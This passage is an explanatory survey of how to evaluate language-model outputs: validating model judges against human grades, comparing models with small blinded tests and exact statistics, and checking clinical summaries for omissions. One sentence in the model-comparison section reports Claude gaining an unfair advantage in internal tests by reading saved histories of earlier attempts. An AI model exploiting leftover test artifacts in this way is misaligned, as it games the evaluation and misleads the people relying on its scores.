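Ulurmak and Kurban warn that agreement among several models is not enough to validate a model judge. They recommend comparing the judge with human grades or the results of the task, and testing whether its verdicts depend on order or style. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) shows how misleading agreement among models can be. Three people and five models decided which facts about a user should affect the answer to a request. Chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.60 between models, 0.43 between people, and 0.30 between models and people. The models marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant, while each person marked about 20%.

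A team can validate a judge in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of outputs from real requests. Collect some difficult cases as well, but report them separately, since they would distort the rates.
2. Have people who know the purpose grade the outputs on each criterion, with two people grading some of the same ones.
3. Use part of the sample to improve the judge's instructions.
4. Calculate coverage and the false failure rate on the rest.
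5. Change details that should not matter, such as the length of an output, and details that should, such as the criterion itself.

Bad outputs are often rare, so a random sample may contain too few of them to measure coverage. Suppose a judge fails 100 of 1,000 summaries. Staff grade all 100 and a random 100 of the 900 that passed. They find 40 bad summaries among the failures and two among the passes. Two in 100 implies about 18 in 900, so coverage is about 40 / 58, or 69%. But the true rate among the passes could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, which puts coverage between about 39% and 95%. Grading more of the summaries that passed would narrow this range.

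Even a mediocre judge can be used to estimate the share of bad outputs fairly well. Suppose the judge fails a share C of bad outputs and a share F of good ones. If p is the true share of bad outputs, the judge fails C × p + F × (1 − p) of all outputs, so p = (share failed − F) / (C − F). For the product descriptions, this gives (0.56 − 0.39) / (0.73 − 0.39), or 50%, close to the true 49%. The correction doesn't work if C or F has changed since the validation, and it doesn't identify which descriptions are bad.

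### Judges that stand in for one user

Some researchers give a model judge information about a particular user and ask it whether that user would like an output. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested this approach with MyScholarQA, a system that writes reports on scientific literature to suit a researcher's interests. The system did well in tests with simulated users and a model judge. Then 21 computer scientists tried it on their own questions in 90-minute interviews. They were satisfied with 73% of what they judged, but their complaints revealed nine common faults that the earlier tests had missed, such as overstating the user's expertise.

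Next, four model judges received the same context as the users, plus six examples, and predicted which outputs the users had liked. There were two liked outputs for every disliked one, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better than that. The test was hard because each pair of liked outputs included the one most similar in style to the disliked output. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a judge trained on more data might succeed.

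Zhang and colleagues found that people rated 54.6% of personalised answers no better than generic ones, while model judges gave higher ratings. Several judges favoured answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but the human raters were indifferent to this. The best judge's ratings had a correlation of about 0.37 with people's, slightly higher than the raters' correlation with one another, which was 0.33. The raters were scoring answers meant for somebody else, so the study can't show how well a judge would predict the real user's opinion.

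*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had a better result. Judges given a profile drawn from each person's listening history identified 66% of the episodes that clearly conflicted with that person's tastes. Taste in podcasts is probably easier to predict because it recurs and shows in past listening. The clinician with a one-off question about a new drug will find a model judge more useful if she states the criterion and asks only whether the summary meets it.

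### Attune: scoring rules from examples

People often find it easier to say that one output deserves a higher score than another than to explain why. Attune, a tool that Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) present in *Who's Keeping Score?*, uses such judgements to build and adjust a scoring system. One of their examples is scoring the severity of patients' injuries from 1 to 4:

1. A language model compares a sample of pairs of records and gives reasons for each verdict.
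2. It turns the reasons into criteria, such as whether a patient is unresponsive, and marks every record on each one.
3. An optimisation program assigns the scores that contradict the fewest comparisons.
4. Attune summarises each score group as rules that the user can read and edit.
5. If the user moves a patient from 1 to 3, the program treats that score as fixed and recalculates the others.

With one example per score, Attune matched the expert score for 63% of 86 injury records, compared with 46% for a prompt that another program had optimised on the same examples. The figures were 43% and 31% for essays, and 57% and 54% for the relevance of products to a search. Attune had already reached 60% on the injury records without any examples, so most of its lead there came from comparing records with one another. Written scoring rules helped more than examples did, raising Attune's accuracy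 on those records to 86%, compared with 78% for the prompt.

Attune can still miss criteria. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that it can find only criteria that the records exhibit, and that the model's stated reasons may not be the true causes of its verdicts. Eight experts who tried it checked the criteria early on and rarely returned to them. Some added a criterion of their own, found that no record met it, and took this as reassurance that Attune's list was complete. In an evaluation of patient summaries, the same result could mean that every summary had left out the drug reactions.

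The experts also built their own validation sets of three to eight records each. Agreement on seven of eight records is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 47% to almost 100%. A set this small can expose a bad rule, but it can't show that the scoring is accurate.

### LLJ Cards: recording how a model judge was used

A reader who sees only a final score can't tell whether the team chose its criteria before or after seeing the outputs. Chehbouni and colleagues offer 45 questions for documenting a model judge, divided into five cards on context, criteria, prototyping, the final set-up and its evaluation. Some cover details that another team would need to repeat the work, such as the model's version, the date of access and the full prompt. Others cover what the criteria miss, whose values they reflect, whether they changed while the team tuned the judge, and why the team stopped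 tuning.

In the cards, Chehbouni and colleagues call for a small pilot before full-scale use and for new validation when a team uses a judge in a new setting. A judge that works well on news summaries may do badly on patient histories, where a missing fact matters more. The researchers developed the cards' questions from earlier research and do not report testing whether teams that answer them produce better evaluations. A team could also fill in every card for a judge that rarely applies its criteria.

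Still, the answers give an outsider specific claims to check. A hospital might record that staff added the criterion on drug reactions after grading 40 summaries, and that they measured coverage on 60 others that nobody had used to tune the judge. If they had measured it on the original 40, a reader would know to ask for a new sample.

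## Comparing models on one's own tasks

Once a hospital has criteria that its staff can apply, it can use them to choose between two models or to find out whether new instructions have improved its workflow. Benchmark scores help a buyer make a shortlist, but they are often too close to settle the final choice and leave out some of what the buyer cares about. The One Useful Thing newsletter article *Giving your AI a Job Interview* describes a small test of business advice in which several models each rated the prospects of a drone guacamole-delivery company ten times, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely from other models' ratings. An investor who plans to ask one model about every proposal would want to know about these differences, which an exam score doesn't show.

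### A procedure for a fair comparison

The same steps work for comparing models and for comparing versions of a workflow:

1. Collect real tasks. For a first test, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends 20 to 50 simple ones drawn from real failures, such as those that users have reported. Add some rare tasks on which a mistake would be costly, and count them separately.
2. State the purpose of each task and what a good output must contain. Two experts should be able to reach the same verdict independently.
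3. Fix the context. Give each model the same request, documents and instructions, and start every run afresh.
4. Run each task several times, because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time.
5. Remove the models' names and put the outputs in random order. Someone who knows the purpose then picks the better output or declares a tie.
6. Record the reason for each verdict and keep it with the output.
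7. Hold some tasks back for later versions of the model.

The tasks should include some where the right response is to do less. Anthropic warns that a team testing only questions that need a web search may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. Similarly, a hospital that tests models only on records of patients with drug reactions could choose one that puts a warning in every summary.

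Starting each run afresh matters because leftovers from one run can affect the next. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts.

Hiding the models' names reduces the influence of reputation, though a regular user may still recognise a model's style. Careful blind grading is also slow. One Useful Thing describes the grading for GDPval, OpenAI's test built from professional work. Experts graded results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them, and each question took over an hour.

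It also helps to include a few pairs in which both outputs come from the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a comparison to measure noise, since there is no true difference between the outputs. If the judge usually prefers whichever output comes first in these pairs, its verdicts on the other pairs are suspect too.

How to score repeated runs depends on how the outputs will be used. If a model succeeds on 75% of runs, the chance that at least one of three independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or 42%. The 98% figure suits a programmer who can run tests and discard the failures. A clinician who receives one summary per patient and can't see what is missing has a 75% chance of getting a good one, and only a 42% chance of getting three good summaries for three patients.

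Recorded reasons help a team find faults in the test itself. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" for not matching "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after fixes to the test and with a less restrictive set-up. A buyer who saw only the first score might have ruled out a very capable model.

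### OpenAI's cycle for companies

OpenAI's guidance on contextual evals makes this comparison a continuing cycle of three stages: specify, measure and improve. In the first stage, a company's experts assemble a "golden set" of ideal answers. They also review 50 to 100 outputs from an early version of the system, sort the errors into types and count each type. For the hospital, this review might show that omitted drug reactions are rarer than wrong dates but do more harm.

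The company then tests the system under conditions close to real use, including rare cases where a mistake would have serious consequences. If a model grades the outputs, an expert regularly audits its grades. OpenAI cautions that rubrics can overemphasise superficial items and that some qualities are difficult or impossible to measure. After launch, the company samples its logs on a schedule, sends ambiguous or high-stakes cases to experts, and adds their verdicts to the test.

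This is sensible advice, but OpenAI gives no figures on how well it works and says the field has no settled methods. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a golden set of 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change and chosen to cover the ways a system fails. Because the cases are chosen this way, passing 95% of them doesn't mean that 95% of real requests will go well.

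### TaskEval: generating the evaluator

A team with a new task often has no graded examples and no suitable measure. Widanapathiranage, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *TaskEval*, describe a prototype that generates an evaluator from a description of the task and a sample input. It works in four stages:

1. A foundation model fills in a standard description of the task, including its inputs and outputs, its constraints and the errors to expect. The user corrects the list of errors.
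2. TaskEval proposes a way to check for each error, and the user approves or changes it. The check may be a summary, a visualisation, a model judge or a custom program.
3. TaskEval runs the checks and shows the results in an interface made for the task.
4. The user gives feedback, and the cycle repeats until the plan is satisfactory.

In one of the two demonstrations, a material scientist needed the numbers behind published charts, but the models that extracted them missed some points and misread others. TaskEval redraws the chart from the extracted numbers and places it beside the original, so a missing point shows up as a gap. The user can correct the table directly, and each correction becomes a labelled example for later tests. For questions about documents, TaskEval highlights the passages that support an answer and prompts the user to approve them.

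Widanapathiranage and colleagues checked whether these displays worked. The redrawn chart matched the extracted numbers in 28 of 30 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 78% to 99%. In 27 of 30 document questions, the answer came mainly from the passage with the most highlighted words. They did not measure whether people found more errors with TaskEval than without it. A foundation model generates the evaluator, so someone has to evaluate the evaluator too, and the researchers list this among the project's risks.

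### Vibe-testing

People choosing a model for themselves rarely go to this much trouble. Many rely on "vibe-testing", trying a few of their own tasks and judging how the answers feel. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studies this practice and then tries to automate it.

The first step was a survey of 51 volunteers, 82% of whom had vibe-tested a model. When asked how they judged outputs, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow. Most (86%) had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested, though this doesn't show whether the scores or the impressions were more accurate. Nearly all the volunteers were technical people recruited through posts on sites such as X and Reddit, and 92% used AI every day. People who already vibe-test were probably also more likely to answer a survey about it, so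 the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary users.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They chose these for variety and concrete detail, so the collection shows what people do but not how often they do it. From the two sources, they defined vibe-testing as personalising both what one tests and how one judges the answers. One person might ask for an explanation in terms of cooking and value a friendly tone, while another might paste in a broken program and want only the corrected lines.

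Their automated version follows the same division:

1. A language model turns a short description of a user into a profile of what that user asks for and values.
2. A model rewrites benchmark problems as that user might have put them, without changing the underlying task.
3. Two competing models answer. If only one answer passes the benchmark's tests, it wins. Otherwise, model judges compare the answers on seven qualities, such as clarity and workflow fit, weighted according to the profile.

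The main experiment used 100 problems from MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, and four invented users, or personas. One problem is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. In their versions of it, the beginner asks for plain code with an explanation before each block and some small experiments to try afterwards, while the advanced developer asks for the final code and a very brief note. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user.

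The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same company.

| Prompt | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Neutral rewording | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Personalised | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

The gap between 3% and 91% comes from judging the answers by different preferences, since the original prompts were the same for every persona. The beginner's preferences stayed the same, so the rise from 3% to 77% comes from changing the prompts. Neutral rewording had little effect, which suggests that the added information about the user caused this rise.

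Itzhak and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 often gave short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B gave tutor-like explanations. Those explanations suit a beginner who types a bare request, but GPT-5.1 can also provide them when the user asks. The advanced developer's result probably has a similar cause, since asking for brevity would remove GPT-5.1's advantage of being brief by default. Someone who types bare requests should therefore compare models on bare requests, even if a fuller prompt would get better answers from both.

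Differences in correctness explain little of these results. When the researchers counted as a tie every problem that both models solved, 94% of the comparisons on the original prompts were ties.

### How far to trust the reversal

The researchers wrote the four personas and their weights themselves. As a limited check, they built two profiles from public material and tested each on 25 problems. For a beginner who posted on Reddit, GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 4% to 68%, much as it had for the invented beginner. For an advanced programming channel on YouTube, it rose from 28% to 53%, although it had fallen for the invented advanced developer. The channel makes tutorials and values simple explanations, so a label such as "advanced" may not reliably indicate what someone wants.

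A personalised prompt is also longer and more specific than the original, so Itzhak and colleagues tested adding only one to three words, such as "simple" for the beginner or "efficient" for the advanced developer. GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 3% to 16% for the beginner and fell from 91% to 84% for the advanced developer. Length alone therefore can't explain the shift, but most of it required the fuller rewrite.

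The choice of judges affected which model came out ahead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were two of the three judges comparing their own outputs. Without their votes, GPT-5.1 still won 72% of the personalised comparisons for the beginner, but its win rate for the advanced developer fell from 58% to 40%. In another check, Qwen3-32B wrote the personalised prompts in place of GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 did not judge. GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner then rose from 4% to 40%, which still left it behind. The evidence that the wording of a task can change a comparison is therefore stronger than the evidence about which model a given user should choose.

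Tests with human judges were inconclusive on this point. Six graduate students each made 12 comparisons without knowing which model had written which answer. On the original prompts, they agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the model judges 89% of the time. These figures probably overstate agreement, because the researchers had selected cases with shorter answers on which at least two model judges agreed. On the personalised prompts, the students agreed with each other only 40% of the time and with the model judges 50% of the time, no better than chance. There were only eight such cases, and some students admitted to skimming the longest answers. The students were also judging for somebody else, unlike a person choosing a model for her own work.

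### What 20 comparisons can show

Suppose a clinician compares two models on 20 patient histories and prefers model A's summary for 15 of them. If neither model were really better for her purpose, each verdict would be like a coin toss. The chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 heads. Model B could have won by the same margin, so the p-value is twice this, or about 0.04. With 14 wins, it is about 0.12. One summary can therefore move the result across the customary threshold of 0.05. Ties carry no information in this calculation, so 20 histories with six ties count as only 14.

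Even 15 wins in 20 leave a lot of uncertainty. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such histories on which she would prefer A runs from 51% to 91%. With 14 wins, it runs from 46% to 88%, which includes 50% but doesn't show that the models are equally good. If she would prefer A on 70% of all such histories, she has only a 42% chance of seeing 15 or more wins in 20. When the models cost the same and switching is easy, choosing the one with 14 wins is reasonable, but a hospital that would have to retrain its staff should collect more evidence first.

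*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula for error bars generally makes intervals too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. If A won all 20 comparisons, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while the exact interval runs from 83% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend simple alternatives that standard software includes.

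The same win rate is stronger evidence when it comes from more tasks. If A wins 28 of 40, the share is still 70%, but the p-value falls from 0.12 to about 0.02. The clinician needs about 50 histories to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 70%, and about 200 to have the same chance of detecting one of 60%.

Adding tasks makes a model's average score more precise than repeating runs does, so 100 histories run once each are better than 20 run five times each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which questions vary evenly from very hard to very easy. Running each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

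Miller also calculates the smallest difference in success rates that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. In one example with 198 questions, this difference is 13.2 percentage points with one run per question and 7.5 with ten. With 20 questions, the same formula gives roughly 42 and 24 points. Small tests can therefore reliably detect only large differences, which fits Anthropic's advice that they suffice early in development, when a single change can have a large effect.

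Measuring the size of each difference can be more informative than counting wins. Suppose the clinician records how many minutes she needs to correct each summary. Model A saves her five minutes on 14 histories and adds one minute on the other six, for an average saving of 3.2 minutes. If the models were equivalent, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. Only 324 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations would give an average at least this far from zero in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.0003. Now suppose A saves one minute on 14 histories and adds five on the other six. It still wins 14 times, but it adds 0.8 minutes on average, and the p-value is 0.24.

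However, minutes don't measure every kind of harm. A's 14 wins could include 13 of the 15 routine histories but only one of the five with a severe drug reaction. Five cases prove little, but that result would be a good reason to test more histories with severe reactions before choosing A.

Comparing more models makes it more likely that one will appear better than another by chance. Five models form ten pairs, and a simple correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by ten. A model then needs at least 17 wins in 20 against another for the difference to be statistically significant. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models, which form 36 pairs. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

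### When the model changes

A comparison goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) notes that hosted services can change without a new version number, and reports evidence that tests for particular risks catch declines that overall scores miss. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of core tasks and past failures after any change to the model, the instructions or the search method, and after major updates to the documents.

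The tasks held back from the first comparison are especially useful for testing a new version, because nobody has adjusted the instructions to suit them. There need to be enough of them to reveal occasional failures. If the new version fails 5% of the tasks the old one handled, running it once on 20 of those tasks has a 64% chance of revealing at least one failure, and running it on 50 has a 92% chance.

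According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, partly so that customers can test a replacement. Testing tools can be discontinued too. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to make existing tests on its own Evals platform read-only on 31 October and shut the platform down on 30 November. It recommended moving to Promptfoo, an open-source tool. A hospital that keeps its tasks, criteria, outputs and recorded reasons in ordinary files can rerun the comparison with whatever tool is available.

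## Checking a single output before relying on it

Even a model that a hospital has chosen carefully can give a clinician a summary that omits a patient's rash. The clinician has the last chance to catch the omission before acting on the summary. Glassman and colleagues divide this check into three steps: noticing a choice the system made, judging whether it suits the user's purpose, and recovering from it if it doesn't. Existing design guidelines mostly cover recovery, for example by recommending easy ways to dismiss or edit a suggestion, but these only help with mistakes the user has noticed.

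Some faults are visible in the output but look right. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary that called a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, "severe" instead of "moderate". A reader who doubts the word can check it against the record in seconds, but if the summary leaves out a drug interaction, there is no word for her to doubt.

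Missing context can also make accurate figures misleading. Glassman searched Google for the chance of having twins at different ages, and an AI-generated answer gave rates of 5.1% to 6.9% for women over 35. The cited page showed that these rates applied only to women using assisted reproduction, and it gave a higher rate for women under 35, which the answer had left out. A second automated answer repeated the same numbers from that page, so it looked like independent confirmation. When she searched for the recommended dose of folate in pregnancy, two answers differed tenfold, so she opened both sources and learned that the larger dose was for high-risk pregnancies.

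Omissions are common in medical summaries. In a study by Kahl and colleagues, ten physicians commented on 147 AI-generated chart summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) counted 46 omissions and five inventions flagged in those comments. The balance between omissions and inventions varies with the setting. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), 47% of GPT-4's summaries had omissions and 42% had inventions. Some of those inventions came from the test itself, because the model filled in words that had been blacked out to protect privacy.

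### From the record to a prescription

The clinician who is considering a new drug could check her summary like this:

1. Before reading it, she writes down what her decision depends on: past reactions to drugs, current medicines and kidney function.
2. She compares the summary with her list. It covers the medicines but says nothing about reactions or kidneys. Either the record contains nothing on these points or the summary left it out.
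3. She looks up the latest kidney results, which are normal. The record's allergy field is empty, so she searches the notes for "allergy", "reaction" and "rash". She finds the note about the rash, from eleven years ago.
4. She reads the surrounding notes to find out which antibiotic the patient had taken, how soon the rash appeared, whether anyone suspected another cause, and whether the new drug is related.
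5. She chooses an unrelated drug or asks a specialist. She also enters the reaction in the allergy field, where the next reader will see it.

Writing the list first lets her notice the gap in step 2, and the surrounding notes give her the context to judge it. If the search finds nothing, she should still ask the patient, because the note may say "hives" or the reaction may have happened at another hospital. This check takes a few minutes and doesn't require reading the whole record, but it works only for facts she knows to look for. Glassman, for example, did not know before her search that the folate dose depended on risk.

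### Showing what a summary left out

Software could help readers find facts they would not think to look for. For a summary, at least, the source documents contain the complete set of information, but the part left out is nearly as long as the original. Doshi-Velez and Glassman propose several ways to make the omitted material manageable.

The system could write a second summary of everything missing from the first, but a model that wrongly classes the rash as unimportant may leave it out of both. The system could instead sort the omitted material into clusters, such as blood tests, physiotherapy and infections, for the clinician to open one by one. If the rash is filed under infections, though, she may not open that cluster.

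Sorting the omitted facts by frequency would probably put routine blood tests first. Sorting by rarity would rank a rash mentioned once in eleven years highly, but also a note about a lost pair of glasses. Facts could also be ranked by how little they resemble anything in the summary. Doshi-Velez and Glassman also suggest using common tasks as a guide, so that a list for prescribers would put drug reactions first. They have not tested any of these aids.

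Lin and colleagues built and tested a related tool, OmitEHR, for summaries of hospital stays. They trained a small model on 5,000 admissions to predict which sentences in the notes clinicians had covered in their own summaries. To check a new AI-written summary, the small model picks the 100 sentences from the notes that a clinician would most probably have covered. A language model then checks which of these are missing from the summary. The process takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents.

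Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71. When a language model ranked the sentences instead, at least one clinician confirmed 83 and both confirmed 17. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions the tool missed, which would have required reading about 580 sentences per admission. They also did not mix in false candidates to test how readily the clinicians would confirm them.

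OmitEHR has learned what clinicians usually include, so it may give a low rank to a fact that matters only for an unusual purpose. Lin and colleagues suggest adapting the ranking to the reader's specialty and question. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead starts from a particular fact, replaces it in the source with alternatives, and measures how much less probable the existing summary becomes. A large change suggests that the summary depends on that fact. The paper tests this method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, without users. Someone still has to name the fact, and a clinician who can do that may find a text search quicker.

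Other aids keep the source available to the reader. GP-TSM, developed in Glassman's group, shows the whole document but prints the less important words in lighter grey. Earlier versions let readers hide those words, but the designers dropped this option because readers couldn't object to deletions they couldn't see. *TreeReader* (2025) shows a summary of each section of a research paper and reveals the original text on request. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) breaks an answer and its sources into separate claims, then marks the answer's unsupported claims and lists the source claims that the answer omits.

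| Aid | Evidence from users |
|---|---|
| Full text with less important words in grey (GP-TSM) | Readers answered comprehension questions more accurately and in less time than with ordinary text |
| Section summaries with the source on request (*TreeReader*) | Readers skimmed and found information better than with a PDF reader |
| List of unsupported and omitted claims (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) | Researchers trusted the model less but edited its text no more |
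| Ranked list of probable omissions (Lin and colleagues) | Clinicians confirmed many of the omissions, but nobody measured the effect on care |
| Omitted facts clustered or sorted by rarity or distance (Doshi-Velez and Glassman) | None, proposed only |

Aids that help people read the source itself give the best results. They are probably less useful for a record of several thousand pages, which is too long to skim even with most of the words greyed out.

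### Ideas and missing voices

A list of ideas has no source document to compare it with. Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest grouping the ideas and pointing out what they have in common. A resident who sees that all ten proposals for public works involve construction may think of a bus subsidy. The system could also group ideas by cost, risk or who benefits, and show which groups are nearly empty. A more technical option is to use embeddings, which represent meanings as points in space, to look for ideas in the gaps between those listed. All of these methods depend on the system using distinctions that matter to the user, so Doshi-Velez and Glassman want users to be able to change those distinctions.

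Asking for a second list is an easy way to estimate how much the first left out. If two independent lists of ten share five ideas, a method ecologists use to count animals gives a total of about 10 × 10 / 5, or 20 ideas. This is probably too low, since models give some ideas more often than others, and it leaves out anything the model would never suggest.

Comparing many lists by eye is tiring. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, designed an interface for comparing outputs and tested it against a plain list. Participants used 10 outputs to help them write an email and 50 to choose between two models. Neither task involved finding missing ideas, so the interface has not been tested for that.

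A summary can also leave out the views of a group of people. Meeting minutes may drop a minority view, and anyone who reads only the minutes will miss it. Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest labelling material by the group it probably comes from, using political leaning or writing style as clues. They acknowledge that such guesses are often wrong, because people in one community don't all write alike. If the system records who made each comment, counting the comments from each group is more reliable. If students from other departments wrote 10 of 40 comments on a course and none of the summary's themes came from those comments, the lecturer can read those 10. The lecturer would need a class list to find students who never commented, because comparing the summary with the comments won't reveal them.

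### A judge, a trampoline and twenty answers

In 2024, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Dictionaries did not settle the question, so he asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard. He read both answers as suggesting that the work might be landscaping, though Bard's was less definite. The answers did not decide the case, but he published them with his opinion and suggested that courts consider using such models to interpret ordinary words.

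In their 2025 essay *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman asked two models the question ten times each. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice. Gemini 1.5, from the family that had replaced Bard before the opinion appeared, leaned towards no all ten times. A chat window shows one answer at a time, so users can't see that another model or another attempt might have disagreed. The essay recommends tools such as ChainForge, an open-source program that sends a question to several models many times and saves the results.

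Later in 2024, Newsom asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means, and took what the answers had in common as a sign that they were probably right. Nielsen and colleagues repeated this too, using software that highlights matching sentences, which made the common core of the 30 answers easy to see in more than 1,800 words. They warn that consistent answers can still be wrong. Gemini's ten answers on the trampoline were as consistent as GPT-4's, and the two models can't both be right. They also cite evidence that consistent wrong answers can make people doubt their own correct beliefs.

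The essay also suggests that judges may turn to language models mainly for hard cases, when other methods have failed. The judges would then have nothing to check the answer against, and the models might be least reliable on those cases. Nobody has tested this on judges, but child protection workers relied more on an algorithm when they were uncertain about a case.

### When a check is worth its cost

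A check takes time, and most outputs may be fine. It is worth doing when

f × d × L > c

where f is the chance that the output contains a fault that matters, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss that catching it avoids, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose 5% of summaries have such a fault, a two-minute check catches 80% of them, and each one caught saves an hour. The check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 60, or 2.4 minutes on average, which is slightly more than it costs. If only 2% of summaries are faulty, it saves 0.96 minutes and isn't worth doing.

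A reader catches a fault only if she notices it and judges it correctly, so d is the product of those two chances. If she notices 90% of wrong dates and judges 90% of those correctly, d is 81%. If she notices only 10% of omissions, d can't exceed 10%, however good her judgement is. L depends on recovery, since discovering the rash after the patient has taken the drug avoids less harm than discovering it beforehand.

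Omissions can therefore make a check take more time than it saves. In Kahl and colleagues' study, they made up about 90% of the omissions and inventions that physicians flagged. Suppose the same is true here, and that reading the summary catches 10% of omissions and 80% of other faults. The share of all faults caught, d, is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80%, or 17%. With a 5% fault rate and an hour lost to each uncaught fault, the two-minute check saves only half a minute on average.

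The check may also give false reassurance. If a fraction f of summaries have a fault, and the reader catches a fraction d of those and never rejects a good summary, then the fraction of passing summaries with a fault is f(1 − d) / (1 − fd). When f is 5%, a reader who catches 80% of faulty summaries reduces this to about 1%, but one who catches 17% reduces it only to 4.2%.

When the stakes are higher, even a poor check can pass the test, so it helps to compare the net savings of different checks. If a fault would waste ten hours, reading the summary takes two minutes and saves 5.1 on average. Searching the record as well might bring the total time to three minutes and raise d to 70%. The two checks together would then save 21 minutes on average, a net gain of 18 minutes instead of about three.

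A department can estimate f from its earlier tests. It can estimate d by planting faults in old summaries and counting how many its staff catch. Some of the faults should be omissions, since a test with only wrong dates would make d look much too high.

### Whether people will check

The main objection to relying on users to check outputs is that they lack the time or skill and trust fluent text too much. Real conversations provide some evidence for this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these replies. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because the records don't show whether people opened links or searched elsewhere, and many of the answers may not have needed a check.

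Experiments with planted errors are more direct. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a model's answers and measured how much of it reached the finished work of 77 participants, who answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), participants who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs and did not read the task properly at the start. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. The others began by making sure they understood the task, which fits the advice to list what matters before reading the output. But they may also have known more, so this habit may not explain all of the difference.

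Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, which suggests that they will be worst at checking the outputs that are hardest to check.

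Results from medical work with language models are less discouraging. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of six physicians removed this, all but the least experienced. The drafts also had six omissions, and when the physicians wrote the notes by hand, they left out the same items 21 times out of 36. The researchers concluded that the items probably mattered little, though people may also overlook the same things as a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison was not designed to show whether physicians caught particular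 errors.

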